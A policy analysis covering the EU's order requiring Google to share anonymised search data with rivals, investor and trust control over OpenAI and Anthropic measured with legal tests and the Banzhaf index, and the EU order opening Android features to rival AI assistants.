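Google's rivals had complained about the filter at a workshop in July 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), DuckDuckGo said the filter removed more than 99 per cent of distinct queries, and the Czech search engine Seznam said 2 per cent of the unique data was useful. Google replied that it knew of no other method that would protect users well enough and keep the data useful.

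In May 2026 Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. The Commission gave the example of "bus from dundrum to red cow", which would become "dundrum to red cow". The two score 0.97 out of 1 for similarity, but the replacement no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that, over 13 months, fewer than 10 per cent of unique queries would keep their original wording.

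### Who qualifies

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the conditions that a company must meet:

- It has run a search engine in the EU for at least two years, or it is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million.
- Its search engine had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, on average, over the past year.
- It is not under EU sanctions, and no country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data-protection risk controls it.
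- It will process the data in the European Economic Area (EEA), or protect them equally well elsewhere.

A search engine needs 50,000 users to qualify, compared with the 45 million that help to make a company a gatekeeper. Google wanted a higher threshold, but the Commission refused because Article 6(11) gives access to "any" search engine. A start-up that needs the data to attract its first 50,000 users still cannot get it. The Commission acknowledges this and suggests that larger recipients may sell better search results to such start-ups.

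Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants and so fall outside the rule. The Commission replied that the legal definition covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the answer takes. A chatbot's search component finds, indexes and ranks pages much as a traditional search engine does. One company told the Commission that it was building its own search engine to handle about 80 per cent of its traffic.

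Wolters Kluwer's article on the April draft warned that sharing data with chatbots could widen their lead over traditional search engines. The decision reduces that risk by forbidding recipients to use the data to train general-purpose AI models, but some risk remains because better search also makes a chatbot more attractive. If most recipients are large AI developers, the decision could weaken Google's hold on search while doing little for smaller companies.

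A search engine can qualify for the data without having the infrastructure to use it. Rijo notes that Bing and DuckDuckGo already have this infrastructure, but that the European search engines Ecosia and Qwant would have to build it.

### What Google must share

As a general principle, the decision requires Google to share the same data that it collects to improve its own search engine, subject to anonymisation. Recipients will get a separate record for each search, with the results shown, their positions and what the user did. Google must deliver the data in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches. Each company can have access for up to five years but must delete each batch after 13 months.

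The shared data includes AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's results, and the first query of each session in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The Commission decided that Gemini also gives access to Google Search, but left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks. Gemini's absence for now is a large omission for anyone interested in AI, because people may do more and more of their searching there.

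Google must anonymise the data in four steps:

1. **Remove identifiers.** These include account names, internet addresses and the exact time of the search.
2. **Remove unusual queries.** A query goes if it contains a rare term or is longer than 95 per cent of unique queries in its language.
3. **Blur the background.** At least 1,000 users must share the same combination of language, device type and region on the day. If they don't, the record shows only the country, and if the group is still too small, Google deletes the record.
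4. **Limit the links between searches.** A recipient can see that the same person made up to three closely related queries in a row, but nothing more about that person's history.

The figure of 10 to 20 per cent covers only the rare-term test, so the four steps together will remove more. The length limit may affect chatbots most, because people write to them in long sentences. Google must calculate the limit from searches made in 2025. If the limit stays fixed while queries get longer, it will remove a growing share of them.

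Google also removes the web addresses behind advertisements. In one of the Commission's examples, "odm" can refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. Of the people who search for it, 70 per cent click on a hockey advertisement, 10 per cent on an ordinary hockey link and 20 per cent on an ordinary link about manufacturers. A rival that saw only the ordinary links would conclude that most people want manufacturers. Under the decision, it will also see that 70 per cent clicked on an advertisement. That should make it less confident in that conclusion, but it won't know that the advertisement was about hockey.

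### Price, audits and disputes

Google wanted to base the price on the data's value. The Commission instead limited it to the extra cost of sharing the data, plus a return no higher than Google's average cost of capital. Google may add a further margin for very large recipients, or if it shows that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting them. Small and medium-sized companies do not pay that margin.

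The price of access will depend partly on how many companies seek it early. Google divides the shared one-off costs by the number of companies that have started an audit or qualified within six months of the decision. If those costs were €10 million, each company would pay €2 million if there were five of them, or €5 million if there were two. Companies that join later pay the same amount, so low early uptake could keep the price high for everyone.

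Independent auditors have to check a recipient before it gets any data, again within six months and then every year. The Commission can order extra audits. Aurélien Mähl, who works on public policy for DuckDuckGo, complained on a podcast that no outside auditor checks the costs and filters that Google reports. The complaint is fair, although DuckDuckGo has an interest in getting cheap, detailed data. The Commission may audit Google's costs itself, and Google has to report every quarter how many queries each filter removed. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how closely the Commission checks the figures.

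The decision has provisions on refusing, suspending and ending access, but the European Commission's published guidance does not describe a procedure for a company that thinks Google has wrongly rejected it or charged too much. According to PPC Land (2026), under the April draft a recipient would have its access suspended if it failed to deliver its annual audit report, and would lose access permanently if it did not correct this within three months.

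Google had to finish the dataset by November 2026 and must set final prices by January 2027. Sharing starts that month, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

### Google's privacy objection

Google says that the Commission's method does not make people anonymous, because a combination of ordinary words can identify someone. This happened after the internet company AOL published search records in 2006 with a number in place of each user's name. People could group the searches by number and work out who one user was from searches that included a surname, a local landscaper and the name of a housing development.

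In April 2026 Google told reporters that, under the draft rules, its security team had linked searches, including some about pregnancy, to named people in less than two hours. It also argued that contracts cannot make up for weak anonymisation, because nobody could reliably detect when a recipient broke them.

The Commission's main reply is that AOL's records linked all of a person's searches, whereas Google's will link at most three. It also tightened the draft by raising the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000, and says 95 per cent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data and may not try to identify anyone.

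The Commission also disputed what Google's test had shown. Google used 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, without the safeguards that recipients must have, and presented hand-picked worst cases. In the Commission's view the risk is too high if an attacker could do any of the following with high certainty:

- find the searches of a chosen person, with significant probability
- identify who made a randomly chosen search, with significant probability
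- identify large numbers of people by fairly simple methods.

It found that Google's examples met none of these conditions.

The Commission's experts tried to work out which searches came from the same person. For queries on similar topics, in groups of 1,000, they were right as little as 10 per cent of the time. For very similar queries, in groups of 5,000, they were right about half the time, which their report had given as 20 per cent until Google spotted the mistake. They also had a language model suggest 30,000 sets of searches that might belong together, and checked the five most sensitive by hand. None directly identified anyone, but five is a very small sample.

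The Commission's results are compatible with Google's. Google showed that an expert team could identify some people under the draft rules, while the Commission showed that identifying many people would be difficult. It is still unknown how many people an attacker could identify under the final rules.

Outside experts gave the Commission qualified support. Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, wrote in May that the remaining risk must be insignificant in practice and that the board's comments were not a general endorsement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the overall approach sound and the privacy protections the most detailed any regulator had put forward (*Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing*, 2026). But it objected that the draft did not specify how much risk was acceptable or explain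 why the Commission had chosen numbers such as 50 users.

The institute also wanted independent experts to keep testing the data, because Google benefits from strict filters and its rivals from loose ones. Some evidence supports its concern about interested parties, since Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents to the Commission's consultation for taking part.

The final decision only partly meets these objections. Its three conditions describe an unacceptable risk but leave "significant probability" and "high certainty" unquantified. The Commission will review the measures within two years and may change them in response to independent tests, but it has apparently not given independent experts a permanent role in carrying out those tests.

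### The American remedy

In *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In his remedies ruling of 2 September 2025, he ordered Google to share data with "qualified competitors". They must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, show that they plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to US national security. The definition does not require a minimum number of users.

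The US Justice Department and the states that sued Google decide who qualifies for access, with advice from a technical committee. In Europe, Google first checks its own rivals' applications against criteria that the European Commission set. The American arrangement gives Google less opportunity to delay an application but gives the government more discretion.

Unlike the European decision, the American order covers part of Google's index of web pages. It also covers records of how users interact with results, including data from a Google system called Glue. It excludes advertising data, whereas European recipients will see clicks on advertisements but not the addresses. The US court set the price at marginal cost, which is close to the Commission's formula minus the return on capital.

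Google gave notice of its appeal in January 2026. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The government has also appealed, asking the court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Meanwhile, they disagree about how to carry out the trial court's order, and Google has told that court that the government's demands go beyond the order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

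If Google gets the monopoly finding overturned, the American data remedy will probably end too. The European duty would remain in force, because it depends on Google's designation as a gatekeeper.

### How to tell whether access is meaningful

Both remedies give rivals a right to data. Whether the right is worth anything depends on facts that an analyst can mostly measure.

| Criterion | Google's offer from 2024 | The Commission's decision |
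|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Search engines, without chatbots | Search engines and chatbots with search, from 50,000 monthly EU users |
| Actual recipients | One, which bought a small sample | Sharing starts in January 2027 |
| Unique queries removed | 90–100% | 10–20% by the rare-term test, and more by other steps |
| Delay | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Price | €1.6–9.9 million for a full quarter | Cost of sharing plus a capped return |
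| Gain in the recipient's quality | No published figure | No published figure |

Counting recipients is the quickest way to check whether the programme works. A programme with one customer in over two years has failed, whatever its terms. But a high number would not prove success, since companies might buy the data and find it of little use.

The share of queries passed on is more informative if it counts only those the recipient lacks. In the example of 1,000 searches, the recipient lacks 350 queries. Google's rule passes on none of them, and the Commission's rule passes on 300, or 86 per cent. The rules forbid linking individual records across datasets, so recipients cannot calculate this share by comparing the dataset with their own records. An independent auditor may have to do the comparison.

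The gain in search quality matters most and is the hardest to measure. A recipient could train two versions of its ranking system, one with Google's data and one without, and ask people to judge the results for a set of rare queries without knowing which version produced them. If Google answered 80 per cent of these queries well, the recipient's version without the data 60 per cent, and its version with the data 70 per cent, the data would have closed half the gap with Google. Someone other than Google or the recipient should run the test, for the reason the Knight-Georgetown Institute gave.

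Better search results may not bring the recipients many users. The institute expects data sharing alone to do little for competition, partly because Google pays to be the default search engine on many devices. An analyst should therefore track the recipients' market shares separately from the quality of their results.

No law appears to set a numerical threshold for the concentration of data itself. The Digital Markets Act treats advantages from data as evidence in a qualitative investigation, but its numerical thresholds concern users, turnover and market value. In the search decision, the 50,000-user figure determines who may receive data, and the groups of 1,000 protect privacy.

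The amount of data a company holds would be a poor basis for a threshold, because much of it may duplicate what others have. A better measure is the share of queries that only one company sees, which was 93 per cent for Google in the American trial. Deciding what share is too high would be harder, since a small specialist search engine could also see many queries that nobody else does.

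## Investors and developers: who has authority over decisions

Google alone decides how to run its search engine, within the limits that regulators set. Authority over OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is more divided. Both developers depend on larger companies for money and computing power, and a separate body chooses most or all of each developer's board. The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to what the investor can decide, because some shares carry no votes and some supply contracts include a veto.

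### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than 13 billion US dollars by early 2025. Its returns were capped at a multiple of its investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that Microsoft, the largest investor, could not appoint a director to either the company or the nonprofit. Its first agreements had let it appoint one to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed the right.

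Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came mostly from contracts. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power for several years and had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built AGI, so it could have put OpenAI's most valuable technology outside Microsoft's licence.

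When OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025, its commercial arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent, worth around 135 billion dollars, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control (Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The Foundation appoints and can remove all of OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors.

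The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and attached conditions. Under Delaware's conditions, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can require the company to halt a model's release. Microsoft has no comparable publicly disclosed right, although it owns more than a quarter of the company.

| | Early 2025 | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
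| Microsoft's stake | Capped share of profits | About 27% | No new figure announced |
| Who appoints the company's board | The nonprofit | The Foundation | The Foundation |
| Cloud computing | First refusal on new capacity; API only on Azure | No first refusal; API still only on Azure | Azure is the main cloud, but others can sell the models |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, without AGI | Through 2032, including AGI models | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
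| Payments from OpenAI | Share of revenue | Share of revenue until experts verify AGI | Share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap |

The October agreement moved the decision about whether OpenAI had reached AGI from OpenAI's board to an independent panel, which would verify any announcement by OpenAI. Six months later the companies made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress, so the panel's decision apparently no longer affects what OpenAI pays. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the contract closely, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, both took this change to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

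Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI provided about 10 billion dollars of Microsoft's revenue, or 11 per cent of the total, in the quarter to September 2026. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI's computing power to win a dispute, it would lose one of its largest customers.

### Legal tests of influence and control

Competition authorities have to decide when an investor has enough power over a company for the investment to count as a merger. Under EU law, the test is whether the investor has gained the possibility of exercising "decisive influence". British law has a lower threshold, "material influence", with two levels above it.

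| Test | What the investor can do | Guide to the share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| EU: decisive influence | Determine the company's strategic decisions, or block them | None fixed; over 50% normally suffices |
| UK: material influence | Affect the company's policy | Presumed above 25%; possible from 15%, and occasionally below |
| UK: de facto control | Determine the company's policy without a majority of votes | None fixed |
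| UK: controlling interest | Outvote everyone else | Over 50% |

The British figure of 25 per cent comes from company law. Some important decisions, such as changing a company's constitution, need at least 75 per cent of the votes cast, so anyone with more than 25 per cent can block them. The EU has no such presumption, but a minority shareholder can have decisive influence if other shareholders rarely vote. A shareholder with 40 per cent of the shares would cast 57 per cent of the votes if turnout were 70 per cent. An investor can also have decisive influence through a veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Vetoes that only protect the value of its investment do not count.

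All these percentages refer to votes. An investor with 30 per cent of a company's profits and none of its votes would not trigger the British presumption, but could still have material influence through a loan or a supply contract. The European Commission considered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in 2024 and concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

### The UK decision

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, a few weeks after the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft hired Altman two days after the dismissal and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave. Two days later, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would step down.

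Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. It was too late for the CMA to review how Microsoft gained that influence, so it could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA distinguishes being able to "exert influence" over a company's policy from being able to "determine" it. For example, a supplier that can veto a developer's plan has influence, but would have control only if it could choose the plan.

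The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI in two areas, its investment and its supply of computing power. It also found several examples of influence in a third area, Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's technology. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's API instead.

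Other evidence suggested that OpenAI could act independently of Microsoft. It decided which models to develop, raised money from other investors and made a deal with Apple. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but the CMA thought OpenAI's staff and executives had also been important. Microsoft gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and they were not decisive.

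On 5 March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA therefore found no change in the level of control and no merger to review. It added that this finding did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

Critics suspected political pressure, since the government wanted regulators to focus on economic growth. According to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called the decision a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA's published reasoning doesn't settle whether political pressure played a part, but it shows that timing mattered. The CMA relied particularly on changes that reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft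 for computing, which the companies announced in January 2025, more than a year into the investigation.

The decision is therefore easy to misuse as a measurement. An analyst who recorded only "no merger" would miss the more useful finding, that influence was high. The legal question was whether influence had changed since 2019, while a measure of concentration needs the level of influence at a given date.

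Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their January 2025 report found that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, consultation rights, control rights and exclusivity. The developers had also committed to spend a large part of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developer's technology and business. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law, or that any of the cloud companies controlled its partner.

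### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. After that sale, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which cites the final prospectus. Each of their shares carries the same right to profits as an ordinary share but no vote, except where the law requires one. Microsoft, Nvidia and several other suppliers bought non-voting shares at the same time.

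Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9 per cent. These votes fill three of the board's seven seats.

The other four seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees whose task is to hold Anthropic to its public purpose. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. An analyst should find out who gives that approval, because without that seat the trust would not have a majority.

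The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and influence the company mainly through the directors they pick, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) in the newsletter Popular AI. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. Both accounts could be right if the trust can veto only a few matters, such as changes to its own powers.

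Before the share sale, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops found no such power in the company's charter and assumed it must be in the trust's agreement, which was not yet public. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when enough employees support it.

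The founders' share lapses when fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the board would take longer.

Amazon and Google have other ways to influence Anthropic. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, and it describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026)). Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions. Anthropic also has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments,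 nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Zinner rightly cautions that suppliers' contractual rights do not prove that suppliers have used those rights to pressure the company.

In 2024 the CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. It did not have to settle the question for Amazon, because Anthropic's British business was too small for a review. Both relationships have grown a great deal since then, so neither decision is a reliable guide to how much influence the two investors have in late 2026.

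### Measuring voting power

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a voter's support makes the difference between losing and winning. To calculate it, list every coalition that has enough votes to win. For each one, note which members it could not win without, and count how many times each voter appears. Voter $i$'s index is that count, $\eta_i$, divided by the total for all voters:

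$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_n}$$

Suppose A has 45 per cent of the votes, B 30 and C 25, and a proposal needs more than half.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members it cannot win without |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75% | A and B |
| A and C | 70% | A and C |
| B and C | 55% | B and C |
| A, B and C | 100% | None |

Each voter appears twice out of six, so all three have an index of one third. C has little more than half of A's votes but the same power, since any two of them can outvote the third. If A had 51 per cent, it could win alone and neither B nor C would ever make a difference, so A's index would be 1 and theirs would be 0.

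The HHI barely registers this change. For shares of 45, 30 and 25 it is 3,550, and for 51, 30 and 19 it is 3,862. The voting rule can matter as much as the shares:

| Votes of A, B and C | Votes needed | Index of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 30 and 25 | More than 50% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 51, 30 and 19 | More than 50% | 1, 0, 0 |
| 45, 30 and 25 | At least 75% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 45, 29 and 26 | At least 75% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

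A and B can reach 75 per cent without C in the third row but not in the last, where one more percentage point gives C a veto. This is why the British presumption starts just above 25 per cent.

At Anthropic, the founders' share has an index of 1 in general votes and every other share has 0, so a pension fund gains no voting power by buying more shares. Lichtenberg adds the exception that, if the founders cannot reach a majority, their share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. Seven founders who all vote yes or no will always produce a majority, but six could tie. If one founder left, public shareholders might therefore gain real power, but only on questions that split the remaining six evenly.

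The index can also show the effect of a vacancy. In early October 2026, before the share sale, the trust had filled three of its four board seats. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, and one director chosen by investors. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie. If the trust's three directors always voted together, and the two Amodeis did too, the trust's directors would need the support of either the Amodeis or the investors' director to win. The Amodeis and the investors' director could win without the trust's directors, because the chief executive would break the three-to-three tie. Each group would therefore have an index of one third, as in the first example. A fourth trust director who always voted with the other three would raise that group's index to 1.

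Directors have a legal duty to the company and do not have to vote with whoever chose them, so this calculation shows only what the rules would allow. The Banzhaf index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely and leaves out contracts. Microsoft's index for choosing OpenAI's directors is 0 because the Foundation appoints them all, yet the CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence.

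### Are linked companies independent?

An access count treats a subsidiary and its parent as one party, but none of the holdings described here makes a developer a subsidiary. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have stakes in Anthropic. Microsoft also has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon planned to invest 50 billion dollars in it. If the count merged companies wherever one owns part of another, all five would become a single party, which would be absurd because Google and Microsoft compete in search, cloud computing and AI.

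Ignoring the holdings would be a mistake too, because even shares without votes can weaken the incentive to compete. If a customer leaves Google's Gemini for Claude, Google gets back 13.4 per cent of the resulting profit through its stake in Anthropic. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop worked out in 2000 how to adjust the HHI for this. When a company with market share $s_1$ owns a fraction $f$ of a rival with share $s_2$, but has no say in running it, the HHI rises by

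$$f \times s_1 \times s_2$$

If Google had 30 per cent of a market and Anthropic 20, the adjustment would be 0.134 × 30 × 20, or about 80 points, compared with 1,200 for a full merger. At these hypothetical market shares, the stake raises some concern about prices but is far from equivalent to a merger.

The adjustment does not cover supply contracts, so it would understate Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. It seems best to assess independence separately for each decision. In early 2025 OpenAI was independent of Microsoft in choosing which models to develop, but not in choosing where to host its API. A count of independent developers could include both companies as long as it also listed the decisions by one company that the other could block.

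### Listing the decisions

An analyst can do this for any developer by taking six decisions: whether to train a model, release it, set its price, restrict who may use it, withdraw it, or halt development altogether. For each decision there are three things to find out:

1. Who makes the decision in the ordinary course of business?
2. Who can veto it or force a different one, through a vote, a contract, a law or control of something the developer needs?
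3. Who can replace the person or body that decides?

Anthropic is a good test case because its prospectus disclosed much of its structure and the events of June 2026 showed some of these powers in use.

| Decision | Who normally decides | Who else could block or force it |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Executives, supervised by the board | Suppliers of computing power, if their contracts let them withhold it |
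| Release | Executives, supervised by the board | The US government |
| Price | Executives | No outsider is known to have this power |
| Restrict | Executives | The US government, which approved the users of Mythos 5 in late June |
| Withdraw | Executives | The US government; a cloud company, for customers on its own platform |
| Halt | Executives or the board | Suppliers of computing power, in practice |

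The board can replace the executives, and the trust and the founders can replace the board. The trustees choose new trustees. At the end of 2026 there were four trustees and seven co-founders, so eleven people could normally elect the whole board of a company with hundreds of millions of users.

An analyst relying only on company documents would have omitted the government from the table, even though it turned out to have final authority over Fable 5. The second question therefore has to cover laws and export controls as well as votes.

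OpenAI differs mainly in the release row, because the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Its history also shows why formal power is not a complete answer to the third question. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal authority to replace the chief executive, but four days later it agreed to reinstate him because most of the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. An analyst should record who has the formal power to replace someone, and then who could pressure them into backing down.

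Popular AI accepts that Anthropic's arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety, access and acceptable use to a small group. Giving ordinary shareholders more votes would spread that authority among more people, but not necessarily to users, who have no vote in either arrangement.

### What is still secret

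The CMA's published decision leaves out some of the evidence most relevant to who had authority over OpenAI's decisions. The CMA removed the description of one right that Microsoft had under the 2023 agreement, most of the terms on which OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and nearly all of a submission in which OpenAI described Microsoft's position on five critical inputs. OpenAI had at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. Its later submission was evidently different, but too little of it was published to show how.

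OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are also partly secret. China Daily (2025) reported that Microsoft receives 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The companies have not disclosed the cap on payments they agreed in April 2026, so outsiders cannot calculate when the payments might end early.

Anthropic has published more. The 33 exhibits to its October filing include the trust's agreement, the founders' agreement and several financing contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The company blacked out the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on and the amounts of computing capacity that Amazon's depends on. Rijo also reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12 per cent, but the final prospectus gives 14.6 per cent, perhaps because the cap uses a different definition of ownership.

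Developers could answer most of these questions without disclosing their prices. They would need to publish every right an investor or supplier has to veto a decision, demand consultation, limit whom the developer works with or cut off its computing power, along with what triggers each right and when it expires. OpenAI's list would show whether Microsoft can still block any of OpenAI's commercial plans now that Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive.

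The list would not show how often anyone had used these rights. A regulator with access to internal documents could publish yearly totals of the consent requests each partner received, refused or delayed. These totals would still miss plans a developer dropped because it expected a refusal. To find those plans, the regulator would have to read the developer's internal messages, as the CMA did at OpenAI.

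## Android and rival AI assistants: specifying equal access

Google decides how much ChatGPT can do on an Android phone, although it has no vote at OpenAI. Android is Google's operating system, the software that manages a phone's buttons, microphone, battery and apps. Around 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. Google's own assistant, Gemini, can use Android functions that Google has closed to assistants people install themselves. On 16 July 2026, alongside its decision on search data, the Commission ordered Google to open those functions to rival assistants.

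The order applies Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, which requires a gatekeeper to give other companies effective interoperability, free of charge, with the operating-system features that its own services use. Interoperability means that two systems can exchange information and use it to work together. According to the European Commission, decisions of this kind are binding but only clarify how to comply, so this one neither finds Google in breach nor imposes a fine. Google could be fined if a later investigation found that it had not complied.

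Most people carry only one phone, so a developer whose assistant works badly on it has few other ways to reach them. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) argues that Google could therefore win the assistant market through its control of Android, even if a rival's assistant were better.

### The eleven features

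The decision covers 11 features in four groups. Google may restrict five of them to assistants that have passed a certification process.

| Group | Open without certification | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation: calling up the assistant | Long press on the home button; always-on listening for a spoken wake word | None |
| Context: knowing what the user is doing | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Central access to data that apps store on the phone; context-aware intelligence, such as unprompted suggestions |
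| Actions: doing things for the user | None | Tasks that apps offer to assistants; operating an app through its screen; changing system settings |
| Resources: computing on the phone | AI models built into Android; the assistant's own models; running in the background | None |

The Commission's April 2026 draft listed 13 features. The final version has no separate entry for Google's proactive suggestions and includes access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and other Google apps in the tasks that apps offer to assistants.

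### Ordering dinner by voice

Suppose someone is driving home and asks an assistant to order their usual meal from a local restaurant. The assistant has to hear the request, identify the usual meal, place the order and keep running until it has finished. Before the decision, a rival to Gemini could have failed at any of these stages.

**Hearing the request.** Many phones have a low-power chip that can listen for a wake word while the main processor rests. Android let only Google and the phone's manufacturer use it for this. *A big win for Android interoperability* (Nibeaudeau, 2026) describes the consequences for Home Assistant, a home-control program. Nibeaudeau develops its Android app. The app had to listen with the main processor, which raised battery use from roughly 1 per cent to 15 per cent. It also needed constant access to the microphone, and it stopped listening after a restart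 unless the user made it the default assistant and gave up Gemini.

To understand a food order, the assistant needs the name of the restaurant, the dish and the delivery address, which may be in several apps. Android's central store, AppSearch, lets an assistant look up data that apps have chosen to share. Scott Morton explains that only the default assistant could use it, and that a phone can have only one default at a time.

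If the delivery app has a built-in ordering function, the assistant can place the order by calling that function directly. If not, the assistant can open the app in a separate virtual window and tap through the menus as a person would, which the Commission calls screen automation. Google reserved both methods for Gemini.

To finish the task, the assistant has to work in the background, because the driver is probably looking at a map. Android restricted other apps' background activity more than that of Google's own apps. The assistant may also use a small AI model on the phone to recognise speech without waiting for a server. Scott Morton says Google kept the phone's built-in models for its own services. The European Commission describes them as already available to others, but without a guarantee of equal performance.

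A weakness at one stage affects the whole task. If an assistant gets through each of the four stages 95 per cent of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of orders. If it gets through one stage only half the time and the other three at the same rate as before, it completes 43 per cent. If Google closes one stage entirely, it completes none, however good the underlying model is. The user could still open the rival's app and ask for a restaurant recommendation, but would have to place the order themselves.

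### What "equally effective" means

The decision uses Gemini as the benchmark. Google must give rivals interoperability "equally effective" to what its own services have. Nibeaudeau reports that this covers ease of use, speed and energy consumption. An assistant that took three times as long as Gemini to order dinner because Android slowed it down would not have equal access.

Several more specific requirements make the standard easier to check:

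- Google may not add user friction or unnecessarily cumbersome settings.
- It may not make access depend on being the default assistant.
- It must provide complete documentation and technical help, and let developers test the features before offering them to users.
- When it adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.
- The features must work on Android devices from other manufacturers as well as Google's own.

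The rule on friction responds to earlier cases. Scott Morton notes that platforms have used repeated permission requests and warnings to defeat users' choices, and that Google made other ways of installing Android apps technically available but practically useless. This part of the standard is fairly easy to enforce because anyone can count the extra permission and warning screens.

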